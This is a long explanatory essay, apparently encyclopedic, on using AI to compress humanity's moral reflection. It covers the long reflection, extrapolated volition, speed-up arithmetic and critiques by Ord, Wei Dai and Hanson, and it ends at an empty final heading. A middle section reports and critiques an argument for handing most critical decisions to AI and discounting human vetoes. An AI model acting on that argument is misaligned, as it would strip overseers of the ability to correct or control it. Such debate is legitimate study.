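# Compressing Humanity's Moral Reflection into a Short Time with AI

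## What it means to compress moral reflection

Compressing moral reflection means using advanced AI, or computer models of human minds, to do in a short time the moral thinking that would otherwise take people centuries. The proposal is to finish a thousand years of moral thought within one year. It grew out of an older and slower proposal, the *long reflection*. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggested that humanity, once secure against extinction, should think at length about what is good before making irreversible choices about its future, such as how to settle other star systems.

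Both proposals are motivated by a worry about *lock-in*, which means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. In a 2018 interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill pointed to Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics but still thought slavery was justified. People today probably hold some views that are as bad, and they cannot tell which ones. If they lock in their values before they find out, those mistakes will become permanent. Advocates of compression accept this argument but doubt that the reflection has to take so many years.

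### Clock time and thinking time

*Wall-clock time* is time as it passes for ordinary humans in the outside world. *Subjective time* is time as it passes for a reasoner, and it may run faster. The *speed-up factor* is subjective time divided by wall-clock time. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a reasoner goes through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, or one subjective year in a little under nine hours.

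The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered larger speedups in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed are equivalent to nearly six years at human speed. At a million times human speed, a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These calculations don't show whether that work would bring a thousand years' worth of moral progress.

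People outside the machine still think at normal speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, includes a thought experiment. Suppose technology had advanced between 1925 and 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration of technology would limit people in roughly the same way, because they would have a tenth of the time to decide how to respond to each development. A tenfold acceleration of moral philosophy would have much the same effect if humans are supposed to follow the arguments.

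### What a thousand years of reflection contains

The phrase "a thousand years of reflection" combines three quantities that grow together in ordinary history but grow at different rates once machines do the thinking.

*Person-years of thought* measure the total amount of thinking done. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. For example, a theory must exist before anyone can object to it, and someone must raise an objection before anyone can answer it. *Lived years* are the years a society spends living with the results of its choices, for instance by raising children under a new law and seeing how they turn out.

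A million reasoners working at human speed for one year supply a million person-years of thought, a thousand times as much as one person thinking for a thousand years. But the longest chain of reasoning they can build is one year long. Increasing *parallel breadth*, the number of reasoners working at the same time, does not lengthen that chain, whereas a higher speed-up factor does.

| Arrangement | Person-years of thought | Longest possible chain | Lived years in the outside world |
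|---|---|---|---|
| A million reasoners at human speed for one year | 1 million | 1 year | 1 |
| One reasoner at a factor of 1,000 for one year | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1 |
| A million reasoners at a factor of 1,000 for one year | 1 billion | 1,000 years | 1 |
| Ten billion people for 10,000 years | 100 trillion | 10,000 years | 10,000 |

The bottom row shows the long reflection as MacAskill described it in the 2018 interview. Matching its 100 trillion person-years in one calendar year would take 100 billion reasoners, each thinking 1,000 times faster than a human. Their longest chain of reasoning would still be only a tenth as long as the longest in his version.

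How much it matters whether we speed up one thinker or add more thinkers depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also lose time communicating. But a group often combines different knowledge and approaches, which could matter a lot for ethics. Nobody knows how many steps in moral thought have to happen one after another.

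The distinction also helps in interpreting forecasts of AI growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run, at a given level of ability, could grow about 25-fold a year. That growth would add breadth, and so person-years, although developers could use some of the same computing power to let each system reason for longer. Neither use adds a year of lived experience in the outside world. A society of simulated people could perhaps live with its own choices in subjective time, but it is not obvious that biological people could learn what they need to know from its experience.

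### Who would do the thinking, and who would decide

Advocates have in mind three means, which a project could combine. The first is fast AI advisers that would work out arguments and objections for people to consider. These advisers might be *superintelligent*, meaning far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The second is *emulations*, computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to think as those people would. Emulations could run faster than the original brains, but nobody has yet built one of a human being. The third is a very large number of AI systems or emulations working in parallel, which could split up the questions and compare their answers.

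None of these settles who makes the final judgement. In 2018 MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans kept the judgement about right and wrong or transferred it to AI only gradually. Although he was sympathetic to the idea that there is a moral truth to find, he thought it reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it. Such an instruction would be an extreme case of a *handoff*, giving AI systems the power to make most high-stakes decisions. His preferred arrangement relies on *ratification*, a decision by people to adopt conclusions that someone or something else reached. Ratification happens in wall-clock time, so it limits how far anyone can compress moral reflection.

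### From extrapolated volition to deep reflection

The idea that a machine might anticipate human moral thinking predates all these proposals for a period of reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's *volition* is to have box B. "Thought faster" works in a similar way. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler one.

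Moral questions require much longer steps than questions about boxes and bananas, and Yudkowsky named three measures of how unreliable these steps are. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. The AI weighs the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity may offset a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to demand far more agreement before doing something positive than before heeding a warning, and to stop safely if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. In this scheme nobody has to live through the reflection, because the AI works out where it would lead. This is about as far as compression can go, though Yudkowsky was trying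 to choose a goal for an AI, not to save time.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the broader family of such ideas, which it calls *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum Wiki's entry *Indirect normativity* explains this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, rather than writing them down directly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, published a formal version in 2012, before Bostrom's book.

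*Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery* (Human Progress) credits MacAskill with the term "long reflection" and finds a forerunner in a 1942 novel by Robert Heinlein, in which a prosperous society starts a "Great Research" into why the human race should go on at all. Ord set out the proposal in *The Precipice* (2020). In the passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), he wants a final answer about which future is best for humanity. That would be the true answer if moral questions have one, or else the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even that is impossible, he would settle for the best conciliation between the remaining views. He guessed this would take "centuries (or more)". The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* entry lists other estimates, up to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

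These lengths were based on the assumption that calendar time fairly measures how much reflection gets done. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, reported that people were by then privately taking seriously a reflection of only weeks, and that wall-clock time was probably a poor measure if very fast AIs did most of the thinking. Ord has kept to the longer scale. In a 2026 reply to Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he said he had pictured the long reflection happening before superintelligence.

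The term *deep reflection* came into use in 2025 and 2026, and its meaning varies. The researcher Jordan Arel first wrote of "optimal reflection" in *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* (June 2025) and had switched to "deep reflection" by October. Arel counts both the long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition as forms of it. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, uses the term more narrowly, for AI-assisted reflection that might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. The narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes deep reflection from the long reflection.

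### Is there anything to find?

*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If slavery is wrong in this sense, it was wrong even when nearly everybody approved of it. On this view, moral reflection can reach right or wrong answers. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared it to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. The comparison suits realism because the factors don't depend on the method used to find them, so a faster method is better as long as it gets them right. A realist can also treat agreement as evidence. MacAskill said he would hope that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would arrive at the same moral view, and that if they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

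*Moral antirealism* is the view that there are no such truths. Reflection can still have a point on this view. *For A Deep Reflection* observes that someone who wanted to fill the universe with beauty would do well to think carefully first, even if beauty is not objective. Another commenter answered the comparison with prime factors by saying that, on one common antirealist view, the goal *is* the output of a procedure the person endorses, and there is no further answer for the procedure to get right or wrong. The choice of procedure then matters a good deal. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, calls a person's values "under-defined" if that person would confidently adopt very different ones in different runs of the same reflection. For such a person, a faster run gives an answer sooner but does not make it any more theirs than the answer from another run.

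### Where the positions divide

A *reflection process* is a way of revising moral views that specifies who reasons, from what starting views, with what information, in what order and until when. Much of the disagreement is about whether different processes, or different starting points, would lead to the same moral views. Such *convergence* would make the details of a fast process much less worrying. The alternative is *path dependence*, where the end point varies with the order of the steps, the starting views or chance events along the way. A compressed process would then reach one of many possible end points before anyone had tried the others.

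People also disagree about what has changed moral opinion in the past. A population's average view can shift because people within a birth cohort change their minds (*intracohort change*) or because older people die and younger people with other views take their place (*cohort replacement*). Faster argument might speed up intracohort change, but its effect is less clear on cohort replacement or on change that depended on new material and social conditions. A related dispute is whether a reasoner who has only thought about a way of life can judge it as well as people who have tried it.

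If a fast process reaches a conclusion, someone still has to check it, perhaps without being able to follow all the reasoning, and people have to decide whether to adopt it. Yudkowsky held that when one person tries to help another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, though he thought different precautions apply to a machine. It is an open question whether that reply should also settle the matter when the argument comes from an AI that has been thinking for a thousand subjective years.

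## The case for doing the reflection quickly with AI

Advocates of fast reflection argue roughly as follows. Humanity is probably making serious moral mistakes that it cannot see, and it may soon be able to spread them to other star systems. The decisions that would make those mistakes permanent will come within years of advanced AI, too soon for centuries of human debate. But the same AI will supply an enormous amount of thinking, and moral philosophy can advance by thinking alone. So humanity should use AI to do the reflection before it has to make those decisions.

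The argument about speed comes mainly from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who wrote *For A Deep Reflection*, has drawn the strongest conclusions from it.

### Moral mistakes carried into space

*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if humans had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they had done so sixty years ago, they might have taken racial segregation. Today they might take factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog, like MacAskill with his example of Aristotle, sees no reason to think ours is the first society to avoid serious moral error.

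This is a persuasive argument that some large error exists, but it is less certain how much value an error would destroy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that acting on the wrong moral theory could lose nearly everything of value, and the main example comes from population ethics. *Totalism* ranks populations by their total welfare. *Critical-level* views count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a totalist civilisation creates a trillion barely happy people with a welfare of 1 each. This adds a trillion units of value under totalism but subtracts nine trillion under the critical-level view.

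People who accept this reasoning still disagree about the numbers. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, guesses that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill was once similarly pessimistic about the future if humanity survives, but now expects it to achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value. Neither figure rests on data, but either would leave most of the possible value still to gain, which is enough for the argument.

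More reflection wouldn't necessarily improve big decisions. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that it would, because anyone who doubts this should want less thinking than we do now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. But a person could consistently believe that ten more years of thought would help and that a million years would lead us astray. One reader of the essay made a similar objection, that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a catastrophic mistake becomes more likely the longer people reason without trying anything out. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai instead doubts that a shortage of thinking time is humanity's main flaw.

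### Decisions that arrive too fast

In a thought experiment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the scientific and political history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later the first bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

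MacAskill and Moorhouse expect *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not. If everything sped up equally, the acceleration wouldn't matter, because the same events would happen in the same order and Kennedy would think ten times faster too. Their thought experiment about people awake for an hour and forty minutes a day illustrates the asymmetry. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

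Several decisions they expect in such a period would be hard to undo. Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds have. Star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely. A regime with loyal automated police and soldiers might never face a successful revolt.

How soon this could start depends on how quickly AI improves. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top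 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the study. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score, compared with about 15 before, a 1.9-fold increase (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI but called this figure a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but removed the evidence for this from the public version.

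AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change in August, and the big revision came three months later. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The 2027 date may well be wrong, but an error of five or even ten years would make little difference here, since a reflection lasting centuries would not fit into the time available either way.

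### Speeding up thought or delaying decisions

When technology moves faster than deliberation, people have as much reason to delay decisions as to think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend some of both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being, so that society can use superintelligence to work out how to govern space before anyone claims it. The paper also discusses slowing technological development as a whole. The leading country could build a large enough lead to proceed cautiously, or governments could require safety tests before a company releases a model. Another option is to start the acceleration earlier, so that it spreads over more years and its fastest phase is less extreme. MacAskill told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he expects the pace to be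 too fast and recommends slowing it.

Advocates of compression can reply that delay is unlikely to last. *For A Deep Reflection* calls a thousand-year freeze on progress untenable, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that regulations without international agreement could give the advantage to countries that ignore them. These worries are reasonable, but they are predictions about politics, and if governments could postpone the irreversible decisions for a century, most of the urgency would disappear.

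The speed argument also gives a reason to doubt that moral reflection can be compressed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help, perhaps a great deal, but think human brains and institutional schedules will still limit good decisions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill found the idea interesting but doubted that such methods would come close to what is needed. He also expected governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies, partly because of procurement rules and data privacy concerns.

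### How fast AI labour grows

The estimate that the number of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year is the product of two trends in *inference*, which means running a trained model.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of running a model of given ability | about 10-fold | The price of GPT-3.5-level output fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments) in under three years |
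| Computing power available for inference | about 2.5-fold | Growth in the stock of AI chips, and in the revenue of AI companies |
| Number of AI systems at that ability | about 25-fold | 10 × 2.5 |
| Human research effort | at most 4 per cent | Growth in the number of effective researchers |

The paper's claim that AI labour is growing 600 times faster than human research labour comes from a 25-fold yearly increase, which is growth of 2,400 per cent. The figure is conservative in one respect, because it doesn't count improvements in ability. Developers could use the same gains to run fewer but smarter models, and one exceptional researcher often contributes more to a field than ten of ordinary talent.

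The weaker of the two factors is the tenfold gain in efficiency. The paper supports it with a rule of thumb that doubling *effective training compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, roughly halves the cost of running a model. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so running costs should fall about tenfold a year too. But a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a less favourable relation for language models, where halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. A tenfold increase in effective training compute would then make models only about three times cheaper to run, and the number of AI systems would grow about eightfold a year, which is still far beyond anything human institutions have managed. The case for a tenfold gain therefore rests mostly on the observed fall in prices, but prices also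 depend on competition and profit margins.

METR's late-2026 figures track how quickly one company's best models improve. They don't directly measure how many copies the world can run or what each copy costs, but they do suggest that progress in ability has sped up since the paper appeared. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match humans' total research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. The AI Futures Project now expects a related milestone in 2027.

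More research labour does not bring proportionally more progress, and the paper allows for two reasons why. Easy discoveries run out, so each further advance takes more work (the "fishing out" effect), and researchers working in parallel duplicate or obstruct one another's work ("stepping on toes"). With both effects included, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. In the paper's cautious scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, effort grows ten-million-fold, which is more than 16,000 times as much growth but yields only about three times as much progress, a little over three hundred years' worth.

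*For A Deep Reflection* cites this paper to support its figure of a thousand years' progress in a few years. The paper's cautious scenario does not reach that figure, although MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a thousand years' progress in a decade was possible. These estimates are for technological progress. Easy discoveries may run out faster or more slowly in ethics, and the paper doesn't estimate which.

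*Convergence and Compromise* gives a much larger figure, saying that each person will be able to run billions of reflections, each simulating what they would think after millions of years, from different starting points and using different methods. If every simulation runs in full, one billion reflections of one million years each for eight billion people take 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> person-years of thought. The most aggressive scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies the effort of about ten million human researchers by 10<sup>14</sup> over the decade after AI catches up with them. That gives 10<sup>21</sup> researcher-years per calendar year, about 1/8,000 of what it would take to finish everyone's reflections in a year. Later industrial growth might supply the rest, or the simulations might predict where a line of thought would end without going through it. The quality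 of those predictions would then matter more than the number of simulated years. *Convergence and Compromise* also expresses doubt that so much reflection would bring people to agree.

### Philosophy without laboratories

This labour would not help much if moral philosophy had to wait for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which requires human trials. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, groups philosophy with mathematics, where people can gain knowledge by reasoning alone (*a priori* knowledge). For example, people can work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already anticipated the choice, without running experiments. So once AI is good at philosophy, progress could be quick.

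Philosophers have never had to wait for laboratories, though, and they still haven't settled most of their main disputes after more than two thousand years, so something else must be holding them back. Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that *Convergence and Compromise* quotes, blames human brains, which he thinks are so badly suited to philosophy that even the greatest philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, better minds could clear up old problems quickly. But philosophers may also disagree because they start from different intuitions, and no argument shows whose are correct. In that case, faster reasoners would produce more refined versions of the same disagreement. Moral philosophers have nothing like the rules mathematicians share for what counts as a proof, which a computer can use to check their work.

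Bentham's Bulldog grants much of this. The essay gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, and makes no prediction about when. It allows that reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent, which would not help an AI that began with the wrong ones. It rates current models as worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. It also holds that AI that was only better than the best human philosophers would probably still miss most of the future's value, because those philosophers are nowhere near agreement.

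It is also doubtful how much of ethics is a priori. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe, even though they cannot directly verify it. People are confident of this because physics, built on centuries of observation, gives no reason to think anything special happens at that boundary. Much moral knowledge could depend on observation in a similar way. A philosopher can examine the concept of equality by thinking alone, but learning whether children do well in a new kind of family depends partly on observation.

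In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill counts simulations and the study of existing data as a priori work, which would cover some of these questions. It would not cover his example of diet, because an ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect life expectancy would take about 70 years, however clever the researchers. Population ethics may be like mathematics and require no such wait, while questions about how to live together may be more like diet. If so, the case for speed is much stronger for the abstract questions that matter to space settlement than for moral thought as a whole.

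### From fast advice to handoff

If AI can think well and faster than humans, one option is not to wait for them. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* takes this position, arguing for a handoff to AI systems that revise their values as they reflect. The argument relies on AI's competence and speed, as well as the hope that AI could be more virtuous than people.

The competence argument is that a world with superintelligence will face problems beyond human ability, even where people agree on the goal. Examples include dividing up space without a ruinous scramble for resources and stopping small groups from using future technology to threaten whole civilisations. Some threats may also need a faster response than any human can give. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting people consult AI but keep the final say to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world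 chess champion, since the beginner would usually veto good moves. He adds that people would probably ignore advice they found strange, such as a recommendation to take the suffering of wild animals far more seriously.

The chess comparison leaves out what a veto is for. Everyone knows that Carlsen is trying to win, and the result of the game shows how well he played. With an AI making moral decisions, people may be unsure what it is trying to do, and no final score will tell them whether it chose well. A veto by less capable people is worth something under those conditions, even if it blocks some good decisions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people need assurance first and sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

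- Alignment. There is strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, either from its consistent good behaviour when it could have misbehaved or from inspection of its internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude. The AI wants to find moral truths, sometimes holds views that people do not, and changes its mind for good reasons. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to test this.
- No lock-in. It remains willing to revise its values and does not try to make its current ones permanent.
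- Coherence. Its preferences are stable over time, which the essay says is not true of current models.
- Intelligence. Its abilities match the decisions people give it, and it receives most of them only once it is vastly more capable than humans.
- Testing. It has already made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company, and people have then spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with it.

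The essay adds that if a handoff comes early, people should keep a legal way to take power back, something like a constitutional convention. In response to the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity, it suggests, among other things, that humans keep control of the Solar System while AI decides about the rest of space.

These conditions take time, and not all of it can be shortened with more computing power. A company has to operate for a while before anyone can tell whether AI managed it well. The period of joint decision-making can go only as fast as the humans involved. Bentham's Bulldog says that the essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when, and that in 500 years people will surely know whether they have solved alignment. But the speed argument is about the years just after advanced AI arrives, when decisions come too quickly for people to handle. If there isn't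 enough time for the tests in those years, then by the essay's own standards people should not hand over most critical decisions during them. If governments can slow events down enough to run the tests, people will also have more time to think.

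## The case for slow human reflection, and the case against planned reflection

Toby Ord thinks people should reflect first and put off superintelligence until they have judged whether it is worth the risk. The economist Robin Hanson objects to any worldwide plan for working out humanity's values before acting, because he thinks the power to enforce such a plan is itself a grave danger.

### Reflection before superintelligence

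*The Precipice* did not explicitly say that the long reflection would come before superintelligence. Ord confirmed this order in his 2026 comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* and described the reflection in more detail. Ideally it would last thousands of years, and nobody would run it. People would go on arguing through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and most technology would keep advancing. Humanity would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. It would not take any of them until people were sure that the risk of that step was low, had found a safer version, or had concluded that they could not avoid the risk.

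Ord's first reason is that humanity does not have to take the risk of building superintelligence. Anyone who wants superintelligent advisers to do the reflecting has to build them first, and if that goes badly there may be no reflection at all. Ord thinks an ideally managed world would instead develop narrower, safer tools like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica.

Ord's second reason is the historical record. He says a messy, unplanned process has led to dramatic moral improvements over the last three thousand years, even though the people able and free to think about morality were often few and cut off from one another. If humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and gives the process long enough, "we should get there". Ord would be cautious about adding a formal procedure, since it could create traps of its own.

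This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who call the last three thousand years progress hold the values that those years produced, and a society that had come to hold terrible values might be just as satisfied with its own history. The record is also a single case, in which wealth, technology and population grew along with the amount of thinking. Still, fast reflection by AI has even less of a record.

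MacAskill's interviews from 2018 suggest that he did not place the reflection before superintelligence, although Ord believed that MacAskill, too, had done so. In passages that MichaelA collected, MacAskill described a humanity with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and he wanted AI systems to do much of the moral philosophy. He also assumes that superintelligence exists in his more recent idea of *viatopia*, a society well placed to steer itself towards a very good future.

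### Wei Dai's list of human flaws

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, also wants to wait, but he thinks the name "long reflection" misdescribes the problem. It suggests that people mainly lack time to think. If that were so, well-meaning AI that helped people to think more, or did the thinking for them, would be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced human intelligence:

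- People have no workable moral framework. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, has serious problems, and so do deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character.
- They are bad at philosophy and at long-range strategy.
- They do not realise how bad they are. His examples are the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of the AI safety institute MIRI, where people tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own competence for granted.
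- Human morality is in practice a kind of status game, and in most places the game discourages careful philosophy.
- People care a great deal about power and status, which one person gains at another's expense, but those who plan for the long-term future hardly ever discuss this.
- They are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible philosophical arguments, and can also go astray without anyone's help.
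- They do not understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know how to go about correcting many of these faults.
- They do not see how the faults interlock, and so put too much trust in partial solutions, such as making AI obey humans.

More time doesn't obviously help people like this. A poor philosopher who thinks he is good may spend a thousand years growing more confident in his mistaken views. Relying on AI that sincerely tries to help raises a similar problem, because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. If they find an argument persuasive for bad reasons, both they and the AI may miss the mistake. Wei Dai concludes that humans cannot yet safely build or oversee powerful AI, or serve as the model for its values.

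One commenter questioned two items on the list. They thought FTX was a case of fraud and bad incentives rather than philosophical overconfidence, and suggested that the low status of philosophy might be useful, because a society that honoured theorising above everything else would get little done. Ord was very sympathetic to the list but unsure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim. The comparison is hard to specify because we know of no better philosophers than humans.

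Wei Dai writes that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He hopes that if they preserve the conditions in which this happened and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, progress may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe. Another commenter suggests that part of the explanation is that ideas spread slowly through many people with different blind spots, who point out one another's errors. If so, a few AI models that all think alike could damage the process by doing most of society's thinking.

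If nobody knows what caused moral progress, nobody can be sure that a fast imitation of the process includes the cause, which is a good reason to distrust compression. But people who wait cannot be sure they are preserving the right conditions either, and the cause may already be disappearing.

### Whether security can come first

Ord's plan starts with *existential security*, a state in which the risk of losing humanity's whole future is low and stays low. Wei Dai thinks humanity can reach that state only once it has largely finished correcting itself. Even a world safe from war and pandemics could make an early mistake and never correct it, or could end the reflection too soon out of collective overconfidence. He counts both as existential risks.

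Ord replied that his order was still roughly right, and that people should deal with the current emergencies before settling down to think. He accepts that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification, but he expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is more believable without superintelligence, because no system could then change what billions of people believe within a month.

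According to the EA Forum Wiki, Hanson and another critic, Felix Stocker, raise a related difficulty. Reaching security may itself require irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and space, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to inform. Ord's book has a partial answer, which is that humanity could make its commitment to avoiding catastrophe very hard but not impossible to overturn, much as a constitution allows amendments. This would help with decisions about institutions, but not with a change such as the enhancement of human biology, which later generations may be unable to undo.

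### Hanson's objection

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson begins by observing that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such change for centuries would mean controlling a large part of ordinary life everywhere, whereas preventing nuclear war or pandemics means stopping a few exceptional events. Hanson thinks only something that deserves the name "world government" could exert that much control.

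After generations under such a regime, in a static world devoted to discussing values, many people would come to see that world as proper and even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to stop, and the reflection might go on forever. Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asked why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

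Hanson reviewed MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. One of MacAskill's suggestions was that international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could dominate the rest. Hanson agreed that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt. But he objected that a body strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself lock in the world's values, a danger he said MacAskill had not considered. In *Will World Government Rot?* he added that a single global system is a single point of failure, and that without outside competitors it becomes freer to suppress dissent.

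Hanson's later writing on *cultural drift* gives another reason to value competition. According to *Our Big Oops*, cultures stay workable only if there are enough different ones and failing ones die out fast enough to offset random change. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced one that went wrong. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, activists change its norms quickly, and cultures hardly ever die. Business practices still improve, because one firm can try something new by itself. But norms that everybody enforces on everybody else, such as how many children to have, are no longer tested much. He expects population to fall and innovation then to stop. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* estimates the progress left before that point at a little over half a century's worth at earlier rates.

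A worldwide effort to agree on values would presumably reduce variety and competition further. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson hopes that human-level AIs competing under capitalism could restore the missing selection pressure, provided they arrive before civilisation declines. If he is right, a society that postponed advanced AI for thousands of years might also lose the ability to build it.

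The drift argument has two weak points as a case against planned reflection. First, Hanson predicts stagnation even without a long reflection, so planning would at most make it worse. Second, the cultures that survive competition are not necessarily good ones. Hanson replies that lineages which fail to survive cannot achieve anything else in the long run. That is true, but it shows only that survival is necessary for a good future, not that it is enough to make one. He does not rule out steering culture deliberately, and *The End of Culture* considers how people might learn to do it, though he doubts that present governments are competent enough.

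*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a similar worry to reasoning itself. It argues that war and commerce punish groups that misunderstand the world, and that without this pressure, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable or because they stigmatised dissenters. It cites Japan's centuries of isolation, which as far as its author knows produced no great intellectual advance, and recommends reflecting while the economy grows and humanity settles space. But settling space is one of the steps Ord most wants to postpone, because it may be irreversible.

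### Ord's reply

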